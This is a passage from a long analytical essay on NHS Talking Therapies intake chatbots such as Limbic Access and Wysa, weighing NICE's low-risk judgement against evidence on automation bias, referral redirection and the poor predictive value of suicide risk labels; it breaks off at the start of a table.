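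The publicity left out most of these doubts. A 2023 press release, Business Wire's *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessment and Improve Clinical Efficiencies*, announced that AI had "doubled recovery rates" and almost halved "treatment allocation to incorrect diagnosis". The study measured changes of treatment level, not incorrect diagnoses, and the chatbot it tested had no diagnostic model.

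A modest version of the supporters' claim still holds. Clinicians who had the questionnaires in advance probably finished assessments sooner, and their patients did no worse on the outcomes the study measured. None of the six outcomes was about suicide risk, so the study can't show whether clinicians got better at recognising it.

### Who the chatbot brings in

A chatbot could also improve safety by reaching people who would otherwise never contact the service, since clinicians can't assess someone they don't know about. The main evidence is a study of 28 services that Habicht and colleagues, also from Limbic, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The Mental Elf's independent review, *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, describes the design. Habicht and colleagues took fourteen services that had adopted the chatbot and matched them on referral numbers,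 recovery rates and waiting times with fourteen that used an online form. They then compared about 129,400 referrals from the three months before and the three months after the chatbot's launch.

Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the services with the chatbot, and from 30,425 to 32,240 at the others. Habicht and colleagues report rises of 15% and 6%, but the first figure looks like a mistake. The increase of 5,380 is 17.5% of the original 30,690, and 15% only of the later total. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown at the same rate as referrals to the others, there would have been roughly 3,500 fewer over the three months, or about 250 fewer per service.

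This comparison is stronger than the one at Everyturn because the study counted each service's total referrals, so people switching from the web form to the chatbot wouldn't have raised the figure. The study still can't rule out that services promoted self-referral when they launched the chatbot, or that the novelty wore off after three months.

The increases were larger among some groups that Talking Therapies tends to miss. Referrals rose by 39% among Asian and Asian British people, compared with 8% at the services without the chatbot, and by 40% among Black and Black British people, compared with 4%. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, an article by Limbic's team on Behind the Paper, reports a 29% rise for ethnic minorities as a whole. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% while falling by 5% at the other services, though the number of people was probably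 small. Clinical experts told NICE that they had also seen more referrals from ethnic minorities since services introduced these tools.

Habicht and colleagues looked for the reasons in the same 42,332 comments that Rollwage and colleagues cite. People from gender minorities were more likely than men or women to mention the absence of a human. Asian and Black users more often wrote that the process had helped them realise they needed treatment. The Mental Elf calls the study's findings convincing but is more cautious about these explanations, because the comments the software sorted averaged only 51 characters. Two of the negative themes were "wanted urgent support" and "expected support sooner", so some people seem to have come to the chatbot hoping for immediate help.

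The study also included a randomised experiment comparing Limbic's chatbot with a web form and a simpler chatbot without AI. Participants rated Limbic's chatbot highest for user experience. But they were only imagining that they needed to refer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what someone in distress would do or disclose.

Sin welcomes the wider access but asks what happened to the extra people after they referred themselves. If a service has no more clinicians than before, a rise in referrals may only move the delay to a later stage. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in average waiting times, which is reassuring. Their finding also suggests another explanation for Everyturn's shorter waits, which is that people who book through a chatbot may get earlier appointments while others wait longer, with no improvement across the service as a whole.

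Sin also warns that online referral may leave out the people who most need help, including those with severe symptoms and those without the skills or means to use the internet. The committee also named people whose first language isn't English, since a chatbot may misinterpret what they write. A service can limit the harm by keeping its phone line and other routes open, as NICE expects.

### Two registered studies without published results

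Rollwage and colleagues predicted that more specific questions at referral would help clinicians choose the right treatment. Limbic's randomised trial of its older and newer chatbots directly tests this prediction. Limbic planned to run the trial at seven sites, according to the Health Research Authority's official summary, *Limbic*. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Everyturn study, because motivated or less severely ill patients would be equally likely to get either version.

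Syfrah's *NCT05495126* (2022), a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists six main outcomes: improvement in depression, improvement in anxiety, the length of the assessment, the wait for the assessment, the wait for treatment, and the share of patients whose diagnosis at the first assessment matches their diagnosis at the end of treatment. The last is flawed because a wrong diagnosis that nobody questions would count as a success.

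The registry entry, last updated in April 2025, gave December 2025 as the completion date, a year later than NICE had expected. Limbic does not appear to have published the results. They will show whether the newer version is better than the older one, but not whether either is better than a phone call or a web form.

The second study, registered as NCT05678764, is much larger. Find Trial's *Evaluating a tool for accessing talk therapy* lists a planned enrolment of 300,000 people and a comparison of those who used the chatbot with those who came by other routes. The Health Research Authority says researchers would ask patients for consent to link their chatbot answers to their later treatment records. They planned to look at recovery, diagnosis, waiting times, assessment times and staff wellbeing. The study also seems to have no published results. It is observational, so it would share Everyturn's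 problem of patients choosing their own route, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

Both studies exclude people in crisis, which the registry entries define as needing urgent care or being at urgent risk of harm. There are good ethical reasons for this, but it means that even good results would provide little evidence about the patients for whom a risk flag matters most.

### Why NICE judged the tools low risk

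NICE's committee had ten sources of evidence on Limbic Access and three on Wysa. The Wysa sources were all responses to NICE's requests for information. None of them was published research or had a comparison group. Most of the evidence on both products came from the companies or from papers written mostly by people affiliated with them. The committee didn't think this invalidated the findings, but it wanted independent research.

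It nevertheless concluded that the tools are "low risk to use with further evidence generation". Its main reason was that they gather information to help a healthcare professional and don't make clinical judgements independently. The committee also relied on these points:

- People can still refer themselves in other ways.
- Users report high levels of satisfaction.
- The companies told it that their products don't automatically exclude anyone.
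- One clinical expert said that the companies are responsible for managing clinical risk through the NHS's digital safety process.

The approval in NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) covers people aged 16 and over and depends on the companies producing the evidence required by NICE's plan.

This reasoning is sensible if the alternative is a referral with almost no clinical information. The cost is also low. NICE calculated that the licence would pay for itself with a gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per referral, or about two and a half hours in full health. At the NHS's usual valuation of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, that gain is worth £6. If the chatbot gives clinicians a useful start and they still carry out their usual assessment, it's hard to see how the chatbot could do much harm.

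The availability of other routes and user satisfaction are weaker evidence of safety. Someone can be pleased with a quick, friendly referral even if the software missed their suicidal thoughts. Being able to phone instead doesn't protect a person who chose the chatbot and got the wrong tag. The committee noted a lack of evidence about what happens to people the tools send elsewhere, and the evaluations it reviewed did not count cases of missed risk.

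That leaves the clinician as the main safeguard. The committee's clinical experts expected services to use the time saved for better conversations rather than shorten their time with patients. But the 12.7 minutes that NICE cites for Limbic is a reduction in the length of the assessment itself, so at least some of the time saved at Everyturn came out of the appointment. The experts also worried that some products' algorithms might present information selectively and so lead a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis.

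## The case that the clinician's check can become a formality

The judgement that intake chatbots are low risk depends on a clinician assessing each person independently. Critics reply that a clinician can see every case and still add very little. By the time the assessment starts, the chatbot's output may already have influenced which referrals staff read first, how long the appointment lasts and what the clinician plans to ask. The clinician could then miss a mistake in that output that the assessment is meant to catch.

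The people who advised NICE raised parts of this argument separately. The experts' warning about selective presentation became blunter between the draft and final guidance. In the April 2025 draft, NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather information for assessments* (2025), the warning was that selective presentation had "unknown implications for clinical decision making". In the final version, NICE acknowledges that it could make an inaccurate diagnosis more likely. Patient experts also worried about software making "implicit judgements" about a person's condition and influencing their treatment without a formal assessment.

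Two more concerns came from the questionnaire that the EAG sent to experts for NICE. One expert wanted to know how the AI "manages risky utterances from the client". Another respondent, a stakeholder from outside the committee, wrote that the tools should not replace one-to-one assessment or the judgement of trained professionals. The stakeholder agreed that the technology left clinicians better informed and made assessments more accurate, but disagreed that it improved the quality of assessments or let clinicians spend more time focusing on the patient.

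Most of these warnings are about diagnosis, and only the question about risky utterances clearly concerns danger to the patient. Applying the others to suicide risk is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the same summary includes both the suggested diagnosis and the risk tag.

### How a wrong tag could survive the assessment

Suppose Maya, the invented patient tagged "low", had made a plan to end her life and kept it from the chatbot.

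The tag could first affect how soon anyone reads Maya's referral. Limbic told NICE that services typically use tags such as "high/low risk" to prioritise patients. Staff would sensibly start with the people tagged high, so she would wait behind them.

Her answers could then affect the length of her appointment. Between October 2023 and June 2024, one Talking Therapies provider used information from the Wysa assistant to decide the type and length of assessment to offer. It booked 30 minutes instead of the usual 60 for 91% of the people who had answered all the clinical questions. Wysa estimates that its product saves the clinician 16 to 21 minutes, so the appointments were cut by 9 to 14 minutes more than the estimated saving. The EAG pointed out that some of these patients may have had longer or additional assessments in the end. Still, the provider planned to spend less time with these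 patients, although the committee's experts had said that services would not use the saved time to cut contact.

The 91% figure is better evidence that the provider trusted Wysa's data than that the data was good and accurate, as Wysa suggested. A service could book short appointments just as confidently if the answers were wrong.

Finally, the summary could affect what the clinician asks. Limbic told NICE that its reports let clinicians move away from openings like "what's brought you here today?" and go straight to testing hypotheses and exploring possible diagnoses. This may be a relief to patients who have already typed out their story, but an open question gives them a chance to mention something the chatbot never asked about. A clinician who opens with Maya's nightmares and her fear of driving may have a thorough conversation about PTSD and run out of time before reaching her plan.

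Limited evidence suggests that the summary shapes the conversation. In a 2022 evaluation at Mind Matters, the Talking Therapies service in Surrey, a PWP said that Limbic Access made life easier because the available information "dictates how to frame assessments". The PWP meant this as praise, and it is only one person's view, but it describes the effect that critics worry about.

Each of these decisions is defensible by itself. The trouble is that they all rely on the same few answers, so they don't work as separate checks. The effect on safety depends on how often the chatbot misses people and on how much its reassurance dulls the clinician's attention. Suppose that 100 people at serious risk refer themselves, and that staff recognise the danger in everyone the chatbot flags (all the numbers here are invented):

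| Situation | People missed |
|---|---|
| No chatbot, and clinicians recognise 90 of the 100 | 10 |
| Chatbot flags 70, and clinicians recognise 27 of the other 30 | 3 |
| Chatbot flags 70, and clinicians recognise 15 of the other 30 | 15 |

In this example, the chatbot makes the service safer as long as clinicians recognise more than 20 of the 30 people it wrongly tagged as low risk. If they recognise fewer than 20, the service would have been safer without the chatbot, even though a clinician spoke to every patient. The critics could therefore be right even if the chatbot is useful and clinicians aren't careless, but only if vigilance drops by a fairly large amount. The EAG found no evidence quantifying the tools' potential harms. The people a chatbot misses are also likely to be harder to recognise than average, since someone who hides a plan from software may hide it from a clinician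 too.

Supporters can reply that staff have to sort referrals somehow. If staff read them in order of arrival, a person in immediate danger could wait behind 50 people who aren't. Supporters can add that a GP's letter mentioning only "low mood" can also mislead a clinician, and contains fewer clues that something is wrong. These are good arguments against abolishing the tags. But a vague letter has no risk level at the top, and a clinician who knows they have little information has an obvious reason to ask for more.

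### Referrals that no clinician reads

A clinician's check can be a formality in three ways. Sometimes no clinician looks at the referral. Sometimes a clinician reads only the summary. And sometimes a clinician reads everything and talks to the patient, but still defers to the chatbot's assessment. These failures need different remedies. Training clinicians to be more sceptical won't help patients whose referrals nobody opens, and clinicians who are made to open every referral may still defer to the chatbot.

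In the best documented case of no clinician looking at referrals, a service's chatbot redirected 664 of the 3,301 it received. The expert who reported the figure said this also meant the triage clinician did not have to check those referrals against SystmOne (an electronic patient record system) or write individual letters.

These tedious jobs can protect people. A clinician who reads a referral might notice a worrying sentence from someone who is plainly ineligible. The patient record might show a recent overdose. According to the EAG's report for NICE, when a service turns down a referral in the usual way, it writes to both the person and their GP. If a chatbot message replaces those letters, the GP may never learn that their patient asked for help.

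Most of the 664 people redirected may not have needed a clinician. Someone who lives in the next county, for example, just needs the right web address quickly. The evaluators in Surrey also seem to have thought of automatic screening mainly as a way to send under-age people to suitable providers. But even if age and location explained 95% of the redirections, the software would still have sent 33 people away for other reasons without a clinician reading what they wrote.

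The EAG raised a different doubt about the figure, that the people the chatbot redirected might not have referred themselves if the service hadn't had one. Some of those referrals might therefore never have existed for a clinician to read, which weakens both the claim that the chatbot saved clinicians time and the critics' complaint.

### Whether anyone is turned away because of risk

When the companies say their products don't automatically exclude anyone, they may mean that a service chooses the criteria and the software only applies them. If so, their assurance doesn't reveal much about what happens to patients, because the studies the EAG reviewed didn't make clear whether or how services had customised the rules.

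A stronger reply is that the redirection is mostly based on age and GP location, which software can check as well as a person can. This seems right for Wysa, since NICE's description of the product lists only those two grounds. But Limbic told NICE that Limbic Access can send ineligible people to a more appropriate service based on "age, GP location and risk/crisis".

The last of those criteria can't be checked in the way that a date of birth confirms someone is old enough for the service. Whether someone with suicidal thoughts is too unsafe for the service depends on their plans and intent, so no questionnaire score can settle it. A chatbot that redirects people because of risk would be making that decision before the conversation with a health professional that is supposed to inform it.

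Limbic's description may mean that the chatbot shows the person crisis numbers and alerts the service, while still passing the referral on for staff to follow up. Limbic's researchers describe an alert of this kind, and the EAG's summary of the product also mentions one. If the referral still goes through, the redirection adds help without taking any away, and it would be irresponsible for a chatbot not to do it. It would be worrying if the chatbot instead closed the referral and left the person to call the crisis numbers, because the service would then never assess the people most likely to be in danger.

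Limbic's description fits both readings, and different services may have set the software up differently. Any service could find out which reading applies to it by counting the people its chatbot redirected for each reason and checking how many of those redirected for risk later spoke to a member of staff. The committee's clinical experts told NICE that the technology should focus on collecting information about risk for clinicians to use, and should not exclude people before the assessment.

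### Whether other routes are a real safeguard

The EAG responded to concerns about exclusion by noting that the chatbot is optional and people can still refer themselves in other ways. But people may not know about the alternatives. When NICE surveyed people who had used Talking Therapies, 49% said nobody had offered them an alternative to digital technology, and 42% weren't sure whether there was one. Only 9% remembered being offered one, either a paper form or a phone call.

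The survey isn't a direct test of the chatbots, because 87% of respondents hadn't used any of the products in the evaluation. A service may also have had a phone line that it never mentioned. But the results suggest that an alternative can be officially available without most people noticing it. In some services the chatbot is also the main way to refer yourself. Wysa gave figures for services where its assistant is the only online option for self-referral, and in Surrey in 2022, Limbic Access was the only way to self-refer online from a phone.

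The bigger weakness is that other routes into the service mostly help people who dislike chatbots. Someone the chatbot has just sent elsewhere has no reason to phone the same service, because they would reasonably assume it had already considered their case.

### Treatment without an assessment

Starting people on online therapy before any clinician has assessed them goes further than redirecting them. NICE understood that some areas were using digital tools to "circumnavigate assessment" in this way, but it did not name the areas or the tools, or estimate how many people were affected. The remark shows that NICE considered the practice real enough to warn against. It does not show that the practice was common, or that Limbic Access or the Wysa assistant was involved.

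A service might be tempted to do this because its waiting list is long, the chatbot has already collected the scores, and an online course can start the same day. For many people with mild anxiety, this would probably be fine. But someone like Maya, who thinks her main problem is low mood, might start a course for depression while her PTSD went untreated. Nobody would have asked what she meant when she wrote that her family would be better off without her. Even if a therapist supported her through the course, they would meet her only after the treatment had been chosen, and might see no reason to reconsider it.

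This is also why critics care so much about the order of events. The same questions and report can be used to inform an assessment or to replace one, depending on what the service does next. A service under pressure can move from one use to the other without changing the software.

### Clinicians who rely on the summary or defer to it

Even when a clinician does see the person, the check can still be cursory. Any summary leaves things out, so the experts' warning about selective presentation applies even to a well-designed one. Maya's sentence about her family, for example, is in her free text but not in the summary. A clinician with 30 minutes and a page of scores could easily never open the original answers. In Limbic's own data, clinicians spent about two minutes reviewing a referral.

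Limbic also told the EAG that clinicians spent no time collecting questionnaire scores when someone had come through its chatbot, compared with about 4.6 minutes for other patients. Taken literally, this means clinicians didn't go through the PHQ-9 again during the assessment, including its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. This isn't necessarily a problem, because a service can ask patients to repeat the questionnaires online just before the appointment, and a clinician can ask about suicide without using a questionnaire. But if neither happens, the clinician could be looking at an answer that is three weeks old, and the time saved would have come from skipping the check.

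Deference is harder to spot because the clinician appears to do everything right. They read the answers, ask about suicidal thoughts and hear a hesitant "no, not really". They might have asked what "not really" means, but because the record already has a "low" risk tag, the answer seems to confirm it and they move on. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough independent checking.

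Experience could make this problem worse. Suppose that 1 in 200 "low" tags is badly wrong, and that a PWP assesses ten people with "low" tags each week. The PWP would meet a badly wrong tag about once every 20 weeks, and would only find out if the patient told them or later came to harm. Because almost every tag would seem right, the PWP would learn to trust them. That trust would be reasonable in most cases, so telling clinicians to "use their judgement" may not achieve much.

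The EAG recommended training so that clinicians are not "unduly influenced" by the problem descriptors and treatments that an AI suggests. Limbic replies that its diagnostic information doesn't appear to bias clinicians, but the test behind this claim covered extra anxiety questionnaires, not risk tags. NICE noted in its scope that services should consider whether the effect of training lasts. A one-off session is unlikely to outweigh the influence of months of tags that seem right.

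Clinicians can also defer to a "high" tag. Someone might get one for passing thoughts that the service could treat. If the clinician accepts the tag without checking it and refers the person to a crisis team, the team may decide that the person isn't ill enough, and they could end up with no treatment from either service.

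## The case against sorting people by suicide risk at all

Critics who worry about clinicians deferring to a risk label assume that a careful clinician could tell a good label from a bad one. Other critics oppose labelling patients by suicide risk at all. They argue that labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" predict suicide too poorly to guide anyone's care, and that it makes little difference whether software or an experienced clinician assigns them. This position is close to official NHS policy, though it may sound like the most radical one on chatbot intake.

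### What NICE and NHS England tell staff

NICE's *Self-harm* guideline (NG225, 2022) tells staff not to use risk scales or categories of low, medium or high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm. Staff also shouldn't use them to decide who gets treatment or who should be discharged. If a chatbot used a risk score to turn away someone who had self-harmed, the service would be going against this advice.

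The guideline only covers people who have self-harmed, and many people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts never have. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, has no such limit and applies to all mental health practitioners in England. It calls sorting people into fixed risk levels "unacceptable", while admitting that the practice is still widespread. NHS England says practitioners should not describe anyone as low, medium or high risk, and organisations should move their electronic records away from these categories. It also calls it a myth that risk levels standardise care. A chatbot can still ask everyone the same questions without labelling the answers.

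The policy has broad professional support. The British Psychological Society, Samaritans and Mind endorse the guidance. Jeya Balakrishna, who contributed to it, calls tick-box risk assessments "ineffective and outdated" in the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025). HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, has urged organisations to stop asking for evidence that staff used such tools. Some clinicians may therefore have been filling in risk levels because their managers expected it, whatever the clinicians thought of the levels.

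### People judged low risk before they died

The best-known evidence comes from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health at the University of Manchester. Its *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,602 people in the UK and Jersey who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023 within a year of contact with mental health services. Nearly half had been in contact with services in the week before they died. Clinicians had judged the immediate risk low or absent at the final contact in 81% of cases, and that share didn't change over the eleven years.

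Slides from the Inquiry (NCISH, 2024) show that in England between 2011 and 2021, clinicians had seen no immediate risk in 17% of the patients who died, low risk in 63%, moderate risk in 16% and high risk in 4%.

The figures for anxiety are especially relevant to Talking Therapies. An average of 98 patients a year whose main diagnosis was an anxiety disorder died by suicide in 2013–2016, rising to 147 a year in 2020–2023. Clinicians had judged the short-term risk to be low or absent in 83% of these patients. Only a quarter were receiving psychological therapy, so most were not being treated by a service like Talking Therapies when they died. But Appleby and colleagues warn that clinicians can see anxiety as a less severe condition, and a chatbot's "low" tag could easily reinforce that impression.

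The 81% figure doesn't by itself prove that the labels are useless, because it leaves out everyone who survived. Suppose that clinicians rated 95% of their patients as low or no risk (an invented figure). The other 5% would then account for 19% of the deaths, and each would be about four and a half times as likely to die as a patient rated low or no risk. Clinicians also do more for patients they are worried about, and if that extra care saves some of them, the ratings will look less accurate than they were. To find out how well the ratings predict suicide, researchers have to rate a large group of people first and then follow all of them.

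### What the labels predict

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies. Each used several risk factors to divide psychiatric patients, or people who had attempted suicide, into a high-risk group and a lower-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk group died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the lower-risk group. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk group.

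That difference is real, so the categories have some predictive value. But more than 94% of the people in the high-risk group did not die by suicide during those five years. The pooled sensitivity was 56%, meaning that the high-risk group included 56% of those who died. The specificity was 79%, meaning that it left out 79% of those who did not. Prediction was no better in newer studies than in older ones, which went back to 1970. Large and colleagues also found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published, so the true figures may be worse.

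*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and McGill, 2018) estimates how often a "high risk" result on a scale is correct, which is called the positive predictive value. The pooled estimate was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. The self-harm figure is much higher mainly because self-harm is much more common.

A scale can catch more of the people who die by suicide by flagging more people overall, but its ratings may then give staff almost no useful information. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tested four scales on 3,962 cases of self-harm, in which 18 people died by suicide within six months. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule rated 16 of the 18 (89%) as moderate or high risk, but it gave the same ratings to 89% of the people who didn't die by suicide. The modified SAD PERSONS scale, a checklist of risk factors, flagged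 far fewer people, but it rated 15 of the 18 as low risk and none as high.

Machine learning has improved on this, though less than its advertised accuracy might suggest. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies published up to April 2025, found sensitivities between 45% and 82% and specificities between 91% and 95%. In the groups studied, between 6% and 17% of the models' flags were correct. The reviewers calculated that this would fall to 0.1% in a population where suicide is rare.

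### What item 9 predicts

None of these studies tested a chatbot's risk tag. The closest evidence is on item 9 of the PHQ-9, a question that both Limbic Access and the Wysa assistant ask and that Limbic's tag appears to use. Two very large American studies followed people after they answered it.

*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* covered 391,492 patients of the health service for US military veterans, for up to two years. The suicide rate rose steadily with the answer given:

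| Answer to item 9 | Share of patients | Suicides per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 87.6% | 44.1 |
| Several days | 7.9% | 100.8 |
| More than half the days | 2.3% | 146.5 |
| Nearly every day | 2.3% | 175.5 |

Veterans who reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day died by suicide at four times the rate of those who reported none. Yet 222 of the 310 veterans who died by suicide, or 71.6%, had most recently answered "not at all". Each person who gave that answer had a lower risk, but so many people gave it that they accounted for most of the deaths. Some of those who died may have hidden their thoughts because they were ashamed or feared the consequences of admitting them. Others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later.

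*Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) covered 509,945 outpatients in four American health systems. Of those who died by suicide within 30 days of a questionnaire, 36% had answered "not at all" to item 9, so a service that relied on that item alone would have missed them. This figure is probably a better guide to Talking Therapies than the 71.6% found among veterans. Most of the veterans were men over 50 attending ordinary primary care appointments, whereas most of the questionnaires in the 2016 study came from people who had recently had a mental health diagnosis or treatment.

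A worrying answer also does little to predict whether someone will attempt suicide in the coming week. Among people who had these thoughts nearly every day, about 1 in 500 attempted suicide within seven days and about 1 in 10,000 died. The risk of an attempt was still about four times as high after 18 months. Simon and colleagues conclude that predicting suicide in the short term "is not feasible" and that a high score indicates a lasting vulnerability. However, the clinicians usually knew the answers and may have prevented some attempts, so the question may predict them somewhat better than it appears to.

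### Why most flags are wrong

These results arise mainly because suicide is rare, even among people who use mental health services. Suppose, for example, that a service receives 10,000 referrals, that 20 of these people will have a serious event, such as a suicide attempt, and that the risk flag has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%.

The flag picks out 10 of the 20 people. It also picks out 10% of the other 9,980, which is 998 people.

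| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 998 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,982 | 8,992 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only about 1 in 100 flags is correct, and 10 of the 20 people in danger are among the 8,992 whom the software didn't flag. Raising the sensitivity to 80% and the specificity to 95%, near the top of the range for machine learning, would cut the number missed to 4 but still produce 499 false alarms alongside 16 correct flags.

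Suicides are rarer than the events in this example. Appleby and colleagues put the suicide rate among people using mental health services in England at 35.5 per 100,000 in 2023. If people referred to Talking Therapies died by suicide at the same rate, three or four of every 10,000 would do so in a year. The original flag would identify about two of them, along with roughly 1,000 people who would not die by suicide.

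Critics can overstate this argument. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked professional bodies and training providers to promote NICE's guideline, states that risk tools "are wrong over 95% of the time". That figure applies only to the people a tool rates as high risk. In the example, 99% of the flags are wrong, but only about 1 in 900 of the people without a flag goes on to have a serious event. A "low" tag is therefore nearly always right, but a clinician can't use it to identify the ten people among those 8,992 who will have a serious event.

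### Exploring a person's circumstances instead

NICE and NHS England both want clinicians to stop trying to predict who will die by suicide and instead work out with each person what would help keep them safe. NHS England divides this work into a conversation, a shared explanation of the problem (a "formulation") and a plan. The formulation covers at least what makes it hard for the person to stay safe now and what makes them more or less likely to act on suicidal impulses.

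The current difficulty for Maya, the invented patient whom the chatbot tagged as "low", might be that on some nights she believes her family would be better off without her. A clinician who asked about those nights might learn that the belief comes after nightmares, and is worse when she has had to ask her sister for a lift. Maya might also say that she has never told her sister about it, though they are close. These details would give Maya and the clinician something to work on.

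They would then write a safety plan. NHS England gives an example with six parts, and Maya's might read as follows:

1. **Warning signs.** A second night of nightmares in a row.
2. **Things she can do alone.** Get out of bed and put the radio on.
3. **People and places that take her mind off it.** Walk over to her sister's for breakfast.
4. **People she can ask for help.** Her sister, who has agreed to answer the phone at night.
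5. **Professional help.** The numbers for a crisis line and the service, with a note on what Maya finds unhelpful when she calls.
6. **Safer surroundings.** Her sister keeps the painkillers left over from the car crash.

If a clinician agrees a plan with everyone, as the Talking Therapies manual expects, the ten people a flag would have missed get a plan too. A plan can also help someone whose state changes after the appointment. According to NHS England, many people who act on a suicidal impulse had no intention of doing so even minutes earlier, so an accurate answer may be out of date a day later.

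The evidence that risk labels predict badly is stronger than the evidence, at least in the guidance, that this alternative saves lives. NHS England states that a good therapeutic relationship improves outcomes, but gives no figures for deaths or attempts. Like a questionnaire, a formulation depends on what the person is willing to disclose. It also takes time, and a clinician with a 30-minute slot could turn the six headings into another form to fill in.

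### What this means for a chatbot's risk tag

A "high" or "low" tag at the top of a referral is hard to reconcile with guidance that staff should not describe people in those terms. The guidance is addressed to practitioners and organisations and has no separate rule for intake software. But it would be odd to let a chatbot write "low risk" in a patient's record when a psychological wellbeing practitioner can't.

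Limbic's question about keeping safe is also a problem, because NHS England gives "Can you keep yourself safe?" as an example of what not to ask. A yes or no reveals little about the person, and the question makes them responsible for their own safety when they may not be able to manage it. NHS England suggests asking what is on the person's mind about suicide. Software could ask this and pass on the reply, but somebody would still have to read it and ask what the person meant.

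A service could keep its chatbot without sorting people by risk. The summary could show Maya's answer to item 9, her sentence about her family and the time she wrote it, and leave out the tag. A clinician would then have a reason to ask about those nights, without a tag that might reassure them. But someone would have to read the words, which takes longer than reading a tag, and a busy service may have bought the software partly to avoid that.

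### The reply that somebody has to be called first

Supporters of flags can accept nearly all of this evidence and still want them. A safety plan can't help someone until a clinician has spoken to them, which can take weeks. Until then, the service has to decide each day whom to phone. A flag can mean "call this person first" without predicting that they will die, just as a receptionist can fetch a doctor for a patient with chest pain without predicting a heart attack.

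The invented figures also support this side. Phoning the 1,008 people with flags would reach 10 of the 20 people heading for a serious event, while phoning 1,008 people at random would reach about two. That is around 19 calls a week, and each false alarm takes ten minutes of a clinician's time. Most people who get an unnecessary call have probably just told a computer that they think about death, so they may be glad of the call. A positive predictive value of 1% could be quite a good basis for a phone call, though it is a terrible basis for sending someone to hospital or refusing them therapy.

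In its guideline, NICE also asks staff to set priorities. After an episode of self-harm, professionals should establish as soon as possible "whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety". In primary care, they should prioritise referral to mental health professionals if the person's distress or suicidal intent is increasing. NHS England wants practitioners to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". This resembles a flag in some ways, but a person makes the judgement after a conversation, and it applies only for the stated period.

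*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the role of prediction models in assessing suicide risk as debated. A model that performed well on new patients might eventually justify an exception to NICE's rule. Intake chatbots are weak candidates for an exception now, since neither Limbic nor Wysa appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of its risk flags.

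The reply justifies "high" tags much better than "low" ones. A service that needs to know whom to call first needs a list of those people. It doesn't need a reassuring label on everyone else, which a clinician may still be reading three weeks later. The absence of a flag must also reassure people to some extent, but unlike the word "low", it leaves the question of the patient's risk open.

The two sides disagree less about what to do for a particular person than their language suggests. Both would want staff to phone someone who tells a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves tonight, without waiting for an appointment. Neither would refuse a person treatment because of a score, or let a clinician skip asking about suicide because the score was low.

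CHFT, an NHS trust in West Yorkshire, tells staff in *Self harm and suicide screening changes in EPR* that it has rebuilt the adult risk screening tool in its electronic records to fit the 2025 guidance, because they must not use risk scores or categories to make decisions about suicide risk. Staff still do an initial assessment to plan for a person's immediate safety while they treat the self-harm. An intake chatbot could work similarly by sending urgent answers to a named member of staff, with a deadline for calling, and passing on all other answers without a risk level.

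## What evaluations report about missed risk

In the summary of the review that NICE released for consultation in 2025, the EAG reports "no evidence quantifying the potential harms" of intake chatbots. Later in the review, it writes that none of the evidence it reviewed identified any harms to clinicians or patients. Both statements are accurate, but the second could be mistaken for evidence of safety when it reflects the same gap in the research.

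NICE's staff included the second version in the key points they prepared for the committee. The EAG's review was later published in a journal as *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2026), and its abstract also uses the second version. The review's literature searches ended on 13 December 2024, so it doesn't cover research published after that date.

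This is less reassuring because hardly anyone seems to have looked for missed risk, meaning people in serious danger whom the chatbot didn't flag, or whom it flagged but staff didn't reach in time.

### What NICE asked for

In December 2024, NICE set thirteen outcomes besides costs, covering the quality of the information, the accuracy of the clinical assessment, completion rates, access, staff and user opinion, administrative work and time. They did not include missed flags, slow responses to alerts, self-harm or deaths.

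The EAG's summary of what Limbic and Wysa said about "quality and accuracy of the data" has no figures on how often either product's risk flags were right, though the phrase could have covered them. The EAG found no accepted definition of the phrase, and each company supplied its own. Limbic's evidence was mostly about predicting diagnoses, while Wysa's was about how clinicians used the information, for example to book shorter appointments.

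NICE also ended the period of interest at the initial clinical assessment. Suppose a chatbot tags a man as low risk, the clinician agrees at the assessment, and he attempts suicide a week later. The EAG's rules excluded outcomes after the assessment, so his attempt wouldn't have counted. An attempt while he waited for the assessment would have fallen within the period, but none of the thirteen outcomes would have covered it.

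In the scope's "Risk management" passage, NICE wrote mainly about data protection and keeping questionnaires valid and up to date. This makes some sense for a quick review of products that NICE regarded as ways of collecting information. But two people the EAG consulted wanted something closer to patient safety. One expert put "digital clinical safety" among the most important outcomes, and a lay committee member suggested finding out whether the lack of human contact makes people more distressed when they seek help.

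### What the 13 studies measured

The EAG calls its 13 sources on Limbic Access and the Wysa assistant "studies" for simplicity, but five are material the companies sent in response to requests for information.

| Evidence | People or referrals | What it measured | Nearest thing to missed risk |
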